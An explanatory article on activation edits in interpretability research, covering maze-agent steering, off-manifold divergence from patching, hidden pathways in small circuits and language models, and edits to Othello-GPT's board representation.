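# Off-manifold activation edits that produce world states a network never saw in training

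## Hidden states, edits, and two ways an edit can leave what training covered

An activation edit is a change that a researcher makes to the intermediate values a neural network computes as it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters adjusted in training. Such edits are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field. Researchers can use activation edits to study a network's goals. Many networks carry an internal record of their surroundings, such as the position of pieces on a board or the place of a reward, and a researcher can overwrite that record and watch what the network does next. But some edits give later layers values that no real input would produce, or represent a situation that training never contained. The behavior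 that follows may then reveal little about how the network ordinarily works.

### A maze agent and its activations

The running example is a small game in which a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze that contains a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train networks to move the mouse. This method adjusts a network toward actions that earn reward, in this case for reaching the cheese. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for standing still. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later studied the internals of one of these networks. The cheese in its training mazes was always in the top-right 5×5 squares, so a maze with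 the cheese anywhere else is new to it.

The network processes the picture in layers, and its intermediate results keep the rough layout of the maze. About halfway through, they form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 by 16 numbers each. Treated as one vector, these 32,768 numbers are the network's activation at that layer. In channel 55, the positive values are at the cheese's location and move when the cheese moves. Mini and colleagues found eleven such channels by visual inspection. These channels form a location code, the part of an activation that records where something is. The situation that an activation represents is called its world state.

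Most location codes are harder to spot than this one, so researchers usually look for them with a probe, a small model trained to read some property of the world state from activations. A probe for the maze agent would take the 32,768 numbers and output the square that holds the cheese. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a language model that moves toward a goal square in a grid written out as text. Their best probe identified the contents of cells with about 70% accuracy, and its guess at the goal's position was on average less than two steps off, even on 15×15 grids. On 11×11 grids, it reached 75.7% accuracy, while a simpler, linear probe reached 39.1%, so the results depend partly on the type of probe.

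A probe can also read information that later layers don't use. To find out whether the network uses a record, a researcher has to change the record, and can do so in several ways.

The crudest way to edit a hidden state is by hand. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position that matched a chosen part of the maze, and let the rest of the computation run.

Patching takes the new values from another run of the same network. To patch the cheese's location, one runs the network on a maze with the cheese elsewhere, copies the values of the eleven cheese channels, and puts them into the run on the original maze. Every value comes from a real run, but the combination may still be new, because the other 117 channels hold values from the original maze.

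A steering vector is a direction that a researcher scales by a chosen magnitude and adds to the activation. Mini and colleagues built a "cheese vector" *v* by subtracting the activation for a maze without cheese from the activation for the same maze with cheese, both with the mouse on its starting square. The edited activation is *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where *h* is the original activation and α the magnitude. With α = −1 and the mouse still on the starting square, the result is exactly the activation of the cheese-free maze. Once the mouse moves, *h* changes but *v* stays the same, so the subtraction generally gives an activation that belongs to neither maze. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of AI assistants, acknowledges that steering is an off-distribution intervention and that its own choice of magnitude is a conventional heuristic.

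### Why researchers move the cheese on the inside

Behavior alone often cannot show which goal a network has learned. If the cheese is always in the top-right corner of the training mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" predict the same moves. When Langosco and colleagues tested such a network with the cheese in random places, the mouse it controlled ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

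In this literature, "goal" does not imply feelings or desires. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ through the maze. The path may come from a process that pursues some reward, which produces it with probability p_agt(τ), or from an unoptimized policy, which produces it with probability p_dev(τ). A network misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average.

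An agent may miss a target because it isn't pursuing that target, or because it internally represents the target in the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues compared their grid agent's wrong moves with the map their probe decoded. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. Some of that agreement may be chance, since there were only four possible moves, but it is enough to make a simple count of errors a poor measure of goals.

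An edit reverses this procedure, because the researcher writes the map and then predicts the move. If the network pursues cheese and an edit changes its record to put the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse should walk there, even though the picture still shows the cheese somewhere else. A network that only heads for the top-right corner should carry on as before. Goal-consistent behavior means the actions that a supposed goal predicts, given the world state that the edit was meant to create. Since the picture is the same in the edited and unedited runs, any difference in behavior comes from the edit. Mini and colleagues could redirect their mouse this way in many mazes, though not to every square.

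The argument works only if the edit changes the situation that later layers compute from. An edit can also push the output directly toward the expected answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, distinguish the two by keeping the edit fixed and changing the task that follows it. In the maze, that would mean moving the recorded location of the cheese and then altering the walls. If later layers use the new location, the mouse should take a different route to it.

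### Could a real input produce it, and did training contain it?

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that experiments of this kind assume the edited states are realistic for the network, and that researchers often don't test this assumption. "Realistic" can mean two things here, and discussions of failed edits often conflate them.

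An edit can leave what training covered in two ways. First, it can produce an activation that no real input would produce, where a real input is any observation the environment can supply. The activations that real inputs produce at a layer make up that layer's natural distribution, and an activation outside the region they occupy is off-manifold. Second, the edit can produce a world state that training did not contain. Such a world state is unseen, and if the rules of the environment also forbid it, it is impossible.

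| | A real input could produce the activation | No real input would produce the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Training contained the world state | An ordinary run: a maze with the cheese in the top-right region | A crude edit that names an ordinary location: one large number in channel 55, at a spot in the top-right region, while the picture shows the cheese elsewhere |
| Training did not contain the world state | A real maze with the cheese in an untrained place, such as the bottom-left corner | An edit that describes an impossible board: an Othello position that no legal game reaches |

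When the network runs on the real maze with the cheese in the bottom-left corner, nobody has edited the activation, so it is natural by definition. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the reason must be that the network failed to generalize, not that an edit damaged the activation.

The crude edit places the cheese in the top-right region, where it always was during training, so the world state is familiar. But the edit changes only one channel, while the other ten cheese channels still encode the true location. A maze with one piece of cheese would be unlikely to produce that disagreement, so choosing a familiar location doesn't guarantee that the edited activations resemble those from training.

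The impossible board comes from *Emergent World Representations* by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022). They trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far, and then edited its internal record of the board one tile at a time. Of their 2,000 test cases, 1,000 used boards that legal play cannot reach. No legal game will produce an activation that encodes such a board unless the network encodes the wrong board for that game. This does not establish how far the activation lies from natural ones. A network that stores each tile separately might still work well on a strange combination of ordinary tiles, and Othello-GPT's predictions did mostly follow the rules on these boards.

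An unseen world state that the rules allow can fall in either column. A researcher who wants the network to represent cheese in the bottom-left corner might write the activation that a real maze with cheese there would produce, or one that no maze would produce. Only the second edit is off-manifold, though the intended world state is the same.

### What "manifold" means, and how anyone can tell

A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly of many dimensions, inside a larger space. The Earth's surface is an example. It sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. A straight line between two cities leaves the surface and passes underground.

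Activations behave in a similar way. If the maze and the mouse's position are fixed and only the cheese moves, the cheese's row and column determine all 32,768 numbers of the activation. The possible activations therefore lie on something like a two-dimensional sheet in 32,768-dimensional space, though strictly they are scattered points, since the cheese moves square by square. The sheet is curved. If we average the activations for cheese on the far left and far right, channel 55 shows two weak peaks, one at each side, where cheese in the middle would give a single strong one. The average lies on the straight line between two real activations but corresponds to no position of the cheese. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares edits along such straight lines with edits that follow the surface.

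Researchers can only estimate the natural distribution of activations from a sample, which they collect by running the network on many inputs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score the responses of language models, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to sampled activations. It then computes the distance of an edited activation *a* from the center, D = √((*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ)), and by default flags anything with D above 2. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares its edits with the ordinary variation across 3,000 trials. For most natural pairs, the ratio of the two activations' lengths lay between 0.90 and 1.11, and the edits stayed between 0.91 and 1.10. The paper's check on direction is looser, since it reports only that the edits had a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) above 0.99, against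 a natural range of 0.997 to 1.000.

Any such estimate is limited by its sample and by the shape the researcher fits to it. If the sample comes only from training mazes, a real maze with the cheese in the bottom-left corner may look off-manifold, and the estimate again fails to separate the two questions in the table. A Gaussian describes a filled-in cloud, so the average of the activations for two cheese positions would fall inside it and pass the test, even though no maze produces that average.

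### Three common faults and the ambiguity they create

An edit can represent an impossible state, such as a board that no legal game reaches. It can also leave conflicting location codes. Networks often spread information over several redundant pathways, as Barez and colleagues note, so an edit to one copy leaves the others unchanged. Finally, an edit can be too large and move the activation much further than any change of input would. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

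Suppose an edit moves the network's record of the cheese to the bottom-left corner, and the mouse then moves back and forth between two squares. The network may have no goal of reaching cheese, so its later layers receive a usable record of the new position but don't turn it into a route. Or the edit may have left a broken representation, an activation that later layers cannot use as any coherent world state, in which case even a network that does pursue cheese would behave this way. The formal criterion of Langosco and colleagues cannot distinguish these explanations, because the path looks like the product of an unoptimized policy in both cases. If the mouse did go to the corner, that would not settle whether the network pursues cheese either, because an edit can produce the expected behavior through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations and that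 the edit switches on.

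## Why edited activations leave the natural distribution, and when it matters

Patching can leave the natural distribution even though every value comes from a real run, because it replaces only some of a set of values that vary together. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen for almost any shape of natural distribution. They also work out when leaving the distribution matters, using circuits small enough to check by hand. One of their supporting arguments fails that check, but the main example holds.

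### Swapping one coordinate

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the natural activations fill a disc with center *c* and radius *r*. A researcher takes two of them, a source *c* + *u* and a target *c* + *v*, and combines the source's first coordinate with the target's second. The patched activation is *c* + (*u*₁, *v*₂), which lies √(*u*₁² + *v*₂²) from the center.

If the source is the rightmost point of the disc, *u* = (*r*, 0), and the target is the topmost, *v* = (0, *r*), the patched activation is (*r*, *r*), a corner of the square that just encloses the disc. Its distance from the center is √(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2, about 1.41 times the radius. No other pair puts the patched activation farther from the center, because neither *u*₁ nor *v*₂ can exceed *r* in absolute value.

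If the researcher draws both points uniformly at random from the disc, the patched activation lands outside it only about 9.5% of the time (exactly 1/2 − 4/π²). So the proof guarantees that some patches leave the disc if the researcher tries enough pairs, but not that any particular patch does.

Grant and colleagues extend the result to any number of coordinates. They call a set of activations patch-closed if swapping any coordinates between any two members gives another member. A set has this property exactly when it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. To build any such combination (*t*₁, …, *t*_d), we can start from a member whose first coordinate is *t*₁, patch in the second coordinate from a member where it equals *t*₂, and continue to the last. In a patch-closed set, each step gives another member, so the set contains the combination.

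If a patch-closed set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then each coordinate ranges over an interval, so the set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The paper's main text omits the convexity condition and describes such boxes as the only patch-closed shapes. This is slightly too strong, because the four corners of a square are also patch-closed but aren't a box.

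In practice, patching one coordinate requires that the values it can take don't depend on the others. A distribution shaped like a tilted square fails this requirement, because a point near the top corner has little room to move sideways. The maze agent's activations also fail it, because eleven channels track the same piece of cheese and a value in one restricts the values in the rest. Patching all eleven together requires only that every setting of those channels can occur with every setting of the other 117. Even this is doubtful, because a spot that is open floor in one maze may be a wall in another.

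### How far three common edits move activations

To find out what happens in language models, Grant and colleagues measured three methods that researchers already use.

Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. The cheese vector is a similar edit, computed from a single pair of mazes. Grant and colleagues applied mean-difference patching to Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four text positions at every layer.

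They also tested sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features and then rebuilds the activation from them. Researchers often edit a feature before rebuilding. In this test they left the features unchanged, so the only edit was replacing each of 2,000 activations with its reconstruction.

The last method was Boundless DAS. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new axes for the activation space so that a chosen property depends on only a few of the new coordinates, then patches in those coordinates from another run. Boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates to patch. The theorem about boxes still applies, but to the new axes. A natural distribution that is a tilted square in the original coordinates could become patch-closed after the right rotation, but standard DAS training doesn't select for such a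 rotation because it rewards only the expected output.

To compare the edited activations with natural ones, the researchers used Earth Mover's Distance. The name comes from a picture in which one distribution is a set of piles of earth and the other a set of holes, and the distance is the least work needed to fill the holes. With *N* natural activations *h*ᵢ and *N* edited ones *ĥ*ⱼ, it comes down to finding the best pairing σ:

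EMD = min over σ of (1/*N*) Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ − *ĥ*_σ(i)‖

The earth mover's distance (EMD) pairs each edited activation with one natural activation so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. The pairing ignores which activation an edit started from. If an edit turned every "cheese on the left" activation into a real "cheese on the right" activation, and vice versa, every activation would move a long way but the EMD between the two sets would be zero. The EMD can also rise when the edits produce ordinary activations in unusual proportions. Grant and colleagues therefore used a baseline that compares natural activations with the other natural activations that the edits were supposed to imitate.

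All three methods exceeded this baseline. The autoencoder result is the most informative because nobody had tried to change what the activations represented. These methods often produce the intended behavior, but the activations diverged even when accuracy was high. Grant and colleagues add that this divergence does not make the methods invalid.

Some edits stay mostly within the natural range of activations, as in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*. The drift was about equally large at every text position the researchers edited, but only the edits at one position changed the model's stated confidence. If drift alone had caused the change, edits at the other positions should have caused it too.

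### Changes that later layers ignore

An edit can move an activation far from every natural one without changing the network's output. Suppose the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. The null-space of *W* contains every change *v* for which *Wv* = 0, and adding such a change to the input doesn't affect the layer's output. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to the rest of the network, *f*. They define the behavioral null-space at an activation *h* as the set of changes *v* for which *f*(*h* + *v*) = *f*(*h*).

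Whether such a change is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Grant and colleagues give the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) and the change *v* = (1, 1). Multiplying the matrix by *v* gives zero in both rows (1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0), so adding *v* to the layer's input doesn't change its output. The researcher can still safely make claims about the output, but not about how the layer arrives at it, because the individual products all change and those changes cancel only when added.

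Cancellation of this kind can mislead a patching experiment. In an example from the paper's appendix, a layer computes *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄, and the sign of *y* determines the decision. On every natural input *h*₁ equals *h*₂, so the two cancel and only *h*₃ and *h*₄ affect *y*. The target activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives *y* = 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives *y* = −1. Patching only *h*₂ from the source into the target gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with *y* = 1 − 3 + ½ + ½ = −1. This matches the source's output, so *h*₂ appears to determine the decision, although it has no net effect on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues consider such perfectly balanced weights unlikely in practical networks.

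Divergence can also be harmless when two quantities vary together but later layers use only coarse information about one of them. Suppose *b* affects behavior only through its sign, and *b* is naturally 1 when another quantity *a* is low and 3 when *a* is high. Patching *b* = 1 into a run where *a* is high creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the behavior stays the same because *b* is still positive. This divergence is not a problem for a researcher who only wants to identify which directions in the activation space affect behavior. However, the example assumes that later layers use only the sign of *b*, which is difficult to know.

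The slides distinguish finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. Mini and colleagues redirect the mouse by changing channel 55, which shows that the channel is one way to control it. To conclude that the mouse normally finds cheese that way, we would need the edit to work through the same later computations as a natural change. Researchers may also leave the natural distribution on purpose, to check that a direction really has no effect.

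### A circuit with a silent unit

Grant and colleagues use a four-input circuit to show how an edit can give the expected answer by an unnatural route. It has three units, each of which computes a weighted sum and passes it through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

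The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. There are only four natural activations, A1 and A2 for class A and B1 and B2 for class B. The average of A1 and A2 is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the average of B1 and B2 is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Subtracting the second from the first gives the mean-difference vector from B to A, δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The edit adds δ to each class-B activation.

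| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + δ (case 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + δ (case 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

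Both edited activations score as class A, so the edit succeeds completely when judged by its outputs. In case 1, however, the whole score comes from unit 3, a hidden pathway that is inactive for all four natural activations. Removing unit 3 returns the score to zero and undoes the flip.

In case 2, by contrast, unit 3 stays silent, and the three units take the values 0.25, 0 and 0, exactly as they do for A1. The activation is off-manifold at the layer of the edit but natural one layer later, so nothing downstream could distinguish it from an ordinary case of class A. Grant and colleagues nevertheless describe the edit as a whole as crossing the boundary only through an unnatural circuit.

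Even so, case 2 doesn't faithfully reproduce how the circuit recognizes class A. The added vector brings the first two inputs to 0.5 each, which only takes unit 1 up to its threshold. The 0.5 left in the fourth input pushes it over, and among the natural activations only B2 has a nonzero fourth input. So a remnant of class B produces the class-A score. This is harmless for a claim about the later layers, but a researcher studying how this layer uses its four inputs would get a wrong answer.

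The circuit also shows that a behavioral null-space, unlike the null-space of a matrix, can depend on the size of a change, so a direction that is harmless at one magnitude can be harmful at a larger one. Lowering the third input of B1 by 0.5 or 1 leaves the score at zero, but lowering it by 1.5 turns on unit 3 and raises the score to 0.5.

This fits a more general result. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of patching one component depends more on the states of the others as the distance between the original and patched activations grows. This dependence is negligible where the network is nearly affine (a linear function plus a constant) between the two activations. The circuit is affine as long as no unit switches on or off, but even a small edit can switch a unit if the activation is already close to the threshold. For B2,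 unit 1 is exactly at its threshold, and the slightest increase in the fourth input turns it on.

### Why projecting onto class A proves little

Grant and colleagues also project the edited activations onto the convex hull of class A, replacing each with the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations. Unit 3 then becomes inactive and the score is no longer positive. They take this as confirmation that divergence, rather than an ordinary mechanism, caused the flip.

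The arithmetic is right but doesn't support the conclusion. Class A has only two natural activations, so its hull is the line segment between them, the points (*t*, 1 − *t*, 1, 0) for *t* between 0 and 1. Both edited activations project to its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero. The projection therefore undoes the flip in case 2 as well, where unit 3 was never active, so undoing the flip doesn't show that the hidden pathway was involved.

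The midpoint is also a strange standard of naturalness, because the circuit does not assign it to class A even though it is a weighted average of two class-A activations. The average of two cheese positions has the same fault. No other point on the segment has this problem. The score is (*t* − ½)/2 for *t* above ½ and ½ − *t* for *t* below ½, so moving slightly toward either end makes it positive again. The projection lands on the one point where the flip disappears because the midpoint is the mean of class A, which is where the mean-difference vector points.

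The simpler test, removing unit 3, does separate the two cases. The main example still holds, because in case 1 the edit works only through a unit that no natural input activates.

Grant and colleagues also propose a procedure for classifying an edit as harmless or harmful when the null-space covers everything harmless. It fits a flat surface to the natural activations nearest to the edited one, takes the part of the edited activation that sticks out of the surface, and adds that part to many natural activations. If the outputs barely change, the edit counts as harmless. The procedure marks both cases in the circuit as harmful. In case 2, the part that sticks out is (0, 0, 0, 0.5), and adding it to A1 raises the score from 0.25 to 0.5. The procedure correctly detects the remnant of class B, but because both edits get the same result, a researcher could not tell from it which one used the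 hidden unit.

### Effects that appear only in other contexts

An edit can produce the intended behavior in every context a researcher tests but cause unintended behavior in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change.

To illustrate it, they extend the circuit with a class C and a context signal *v*₄, which comes from elsewhere in the network. The three classes now have their own scores, and the highest one wins, with ties going to the class that comes first:

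- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B: 0.25, always
- C: unit 3 + *v*₄ − 1

In case 1, the edited activation has unit 3 at 0.5 and the other units at zero. Classes A and B therefore each score 0.25, and class C scores *v*₄ − 0.5. The tie is broken in favor of A, so the network predicts A, as the researcher intended, unless *v*₄ is above 0.75. In that case it predicts class C, which is unrelated to both the original input and the edit.

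Given the same signal, natural activations switch to class C only when *v*₄ exceeds 1.25, because with the stated weights and unit 3 silent, class C scores *v*₄ − 1 and must beat class B's constant 0.25. A2, whose class-A score is 0.5, doesn't switch until *v*₄ exceeds 1.5. Grant and colleagues write that natural activations would not produce class C below a value of 1, which is true but understates the threshold. The edit is responsible for the wrong answer from 0.75 to at least 1.25, a range at least twice as wide as the 0.75 to 1 that the paper gives, so the correction strengthens their point. The problem doesn't arise in case 2, where the edited activation switches at 1.25, as A1 does.

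A dormant change might be an edit that sends the mouse to the intended corner in every maze the researcher tries, but makes it walk in circles once a wall moves. Researchers can't test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edits diverge outside the null-space and trying the same edit in varied contexts. The second recommendation resembles the fixed-edit test of Shih and colleagues.

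### Do edits in real language models use hidden pathways?

A hand-built circuit shows that a hidden pathway is possible, but not that trained networks contain many. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) had already argued that such pathways should be common, but other researchers dispute this.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) looked for them in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. One task was subject–verb agreement, where the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". The other was choosing "he" or "she" for a person such as a king or queen. The prompts come in pairs with different answers, and an edit succeeds if it makes the model give the other prompt's answer.

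Nobody knows in advance which edits to a real model succeed in the wrong way, so Liu and Chen first planted hidden pathways. In the simplest version, they added units that, like unit 3, compute a weighted sum and pass it through a ReLU. They set each unit's threshold just above the highest sum that any of their test prompts produced. The units output zero on all those prompts and left the model's answers unchanged, but an edit could push a unit's sum past the threshold and turn it on. By running each edit with the planted units enabled and then disabled, they could see which successes depended on them.

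DAS was good at finding these pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, between 81% and 100% of its successes got most of their decision margin from those pathways. On the agreement task, where the models have a strong signal of their own, the share was at most about 7% in the smallest model but 46% to 76% in the two largest. One would expect this because DAS searches for whatever produces the right output, whether or not the network normally uses it. A high success rate for DAS is therefore weak evidence about how the network normally works.

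Liu and Chen also tested how well Grant and colleagues' procedure separates edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism from other successful edits, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The procedure scored 0.87 in a small synthetic network but ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 in the language models, so it is not yet a dependable test. Simple distance from natural activations was no better as a general guide.

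Liu and Chen's own detector works more like removing unit 3. It reruns the edited computation while clamping each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs that end in the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. In models without planted pathways, for any method, model and task, at most 0.8% of standard edits' successes failed this check by losing more than a typical natural decision margin. Failures were more common for a version of DAS that they barred from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on agreement failed when they excluded only the top one or four directions of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found. They call these failures candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway, and later layers may compensate for the clamping in ways that distort the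 result.

The 0.8% is fairly reassuring for pathways that drive individual neurons outside their usual range, since the same check caught 80% to 94% of the pathways of this kind that Liu and Chen planted. But it caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways in which every neuron stays within its own range and only the combination is unnatural. Holding each neuron within its own range only keeps the activation inside a box around the natural ones. In the disc example, that box includes the corner at distance *r*√2, which is outside the disc.

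## Impossible boards and altered mazes in sequence models

Board games allow a cleaner test of edits than most environments, because the rules can determine which moves are legal even in a position that no game can reach. A researcher can edit a network's activations to represent such a position and still know which moves the network should treat as legal.

### One disc at a time

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the center. A move is legal if the new disc traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random games, each written as a list of the squares played. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It never received a picture of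 the board, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

Li and colleagues trained probes to find the board in the activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, while nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of their own, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The researchers then used the nonlinear probe to make edits. They held the probe fixed and changed the activation *x* in small steps:

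*x* ← *x* − α ∂L/∂*x*

Here L measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the target board, and α sets the step size. Editing the fourth layer and every layer after it worked best, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original color, and the new color held only after further edits.

For a target board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors on the 1,000 boards described as reachable and 0.06 on the 1,000 unreachable ones. The unedited network's predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same targets. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the edited network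 chose about 60 wrong moves in total on the reachable boards and about 30 on the unreachable ones. The edits changed the legality of only about two squares on average.

An unreachable Othello board can still have legal moves, because the rule for legal moves depends only on the current arrangement of discs and whose turn it is. For example, no game reaches a board with an empty center square, since the four center squares are filled at the start and stay filled. A program can still check every line on that board and list the legal moves.

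The lower error on unreachable boards doesn't show that impossible positions are easier, because the two sets contained different positions and nobody had matched them for how full the boards were or how many moves each edit changed. The reachable set may also have included impossible boards. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) followed the same procedure and points out that flipping a disc on a real board can produce a board that no game reaches.

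### The same edit on possible and impossible boards

In a fairer comparison, Brodjian and colleagues trained a transformer of about the same size and flipped one disc after each of 1,000 real 20-move openings. They then searched for a legal game that ends on the resulting board with the same player to move. They found one for 441 boards, showed that none exists for 555, and could not settle the other four. More than half of the single-disc flips therefore produced an impossible board.

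They tried three ways of making the edit. The linear edit applies the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading toward the target board. The gradient edit is close to the original method. The inverse map is a small network that takes a board as input and outputs an activation to replace the real one. It was trained on ordinary pairs of boards and activations, so its training data included no examples of successful edits.

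The score covers only the squares whose legality should change, and runs from −1, where the predictions still match the original board, to +1, where they match the edited one. The researchers also trained networks on simpler versions of the game. In two of them, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own color, and in two, discs never flip.

| Rules of the game | Target board | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
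|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reachable | +0.79 | +0.84 | +0.83 |
| Standard | Unreachable | +0.84 | +0.82 | +0.79 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | Reachable | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.78 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | Unreachable | +0.35 | −0.12 | +0.61 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | Unreachable | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | Unreachable | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

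Under the standard rules, results for reachable and unreachable boards differed by at most 0.05, and not always in the same direction. With adjacent placement and flipping, only the inverse map worked well, and it did somewhat worse on unreachable boards.

In the games without flipping, changing any single disc produces an impossible board. A disc keeps the color of the player who placed it, so the number of moves determines how many discs of each color are on the board, and changing one disc makes that count wrong. To get reachable target boards with adjacent placement, Brodjian and colleagues changed two discs of opposite colors at once. The inverse map scored +0.88 on reachable boards and +0.65 on unreachable ones, but on the unreachable boards it damaged the predictions for other squares so badly that the output as a whole barely improved.

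The earlier failures came at least partly from the editing method rather than the impossibility of the boards. When the researchers fitted the inverse map only to activations from move 20, where they made the edits, it scored +0.86 on the single flips that had previously failed, even though the boards were just as impossible as before. A researcher who had tried only the first map could have blamed the network. The improved map still failed at moves by the opponent, though it worked at nearby moves by the same player.

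The game with standard placement and no flipping is different because each square always receives the same color, so every game fills in the same checkerboard. The rules define the legal moves on a board with one disc of the wrong color, but no training game shows what such a disc does. Probes read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network, because a disc's position determines its color. The network therefore doesn't need to record color separately from position. Every edit failed, probably because the network didn't have the color variable that the probes read.

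### Separate squares or local rules

There are two common explanations for why a network trained only on possible boards handles impossible ones. The network may store the board as a compositional code, with an independent part for each square, so any combination of parts is usable. Or it may have learned many local rules, each depending on a few squares, with no rule that checks whether the whole board is possible. Researchers often call the second explanation a "bag of heuristics".

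The main evidence for a compositional code comes from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for one trained on black and white. They could then flip a disc just by adding a fixed direction for its square to the activations at each layer, which gave 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method.

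Nanda and colleagues also erased discs. Nearly all of the resulting positions must be impossible. Each move adds one disc, so the number of discs determines whose turn it is unless a player has had to pass, and erasing a disc without changing the turn breaks this relation. The network's predictions were still almost perfect, averaging 0.02 errors, against 2.73 without an edit.

In the earlier write-up *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda argued that features of this kind can vary independently within the network, even if they are correlated in real games. The results of the first edits were less clear, however. Their strength mattered, one worked only after being moved to an earlier layer, and flipping two discs at once had a weaker and more fragile effect. If the squares were truly independent, two flips should work about as well as one. The larger test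 by Brodjian and colleagues came close to this, with two-disc edits scoring between +0.72 and +0.78 under the standard rules, only slightly below single flips.

Local rules are enough to find the legal moves in Othello, because a move is legal if, along any one line from the empty square, a run of opposing discs starts next to the square and ends at one of the player's own. For an empty corner square there are only 18 such patterns, because three lines meet there and each can hold a run of one to six opposing discs. A network that had learned every pattern separately would find the legal moves on an impossible board, as long as each line on it could occur in a normal game.

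Several studies have found parts of Othello-GPT that work in this way. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reviews some of them. After a move traps discs, one neuron becomes active and updates the network's record of their color. Singh and colleagues described each neuron by a logical rule about the board and found that neurons for the trapping condition were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

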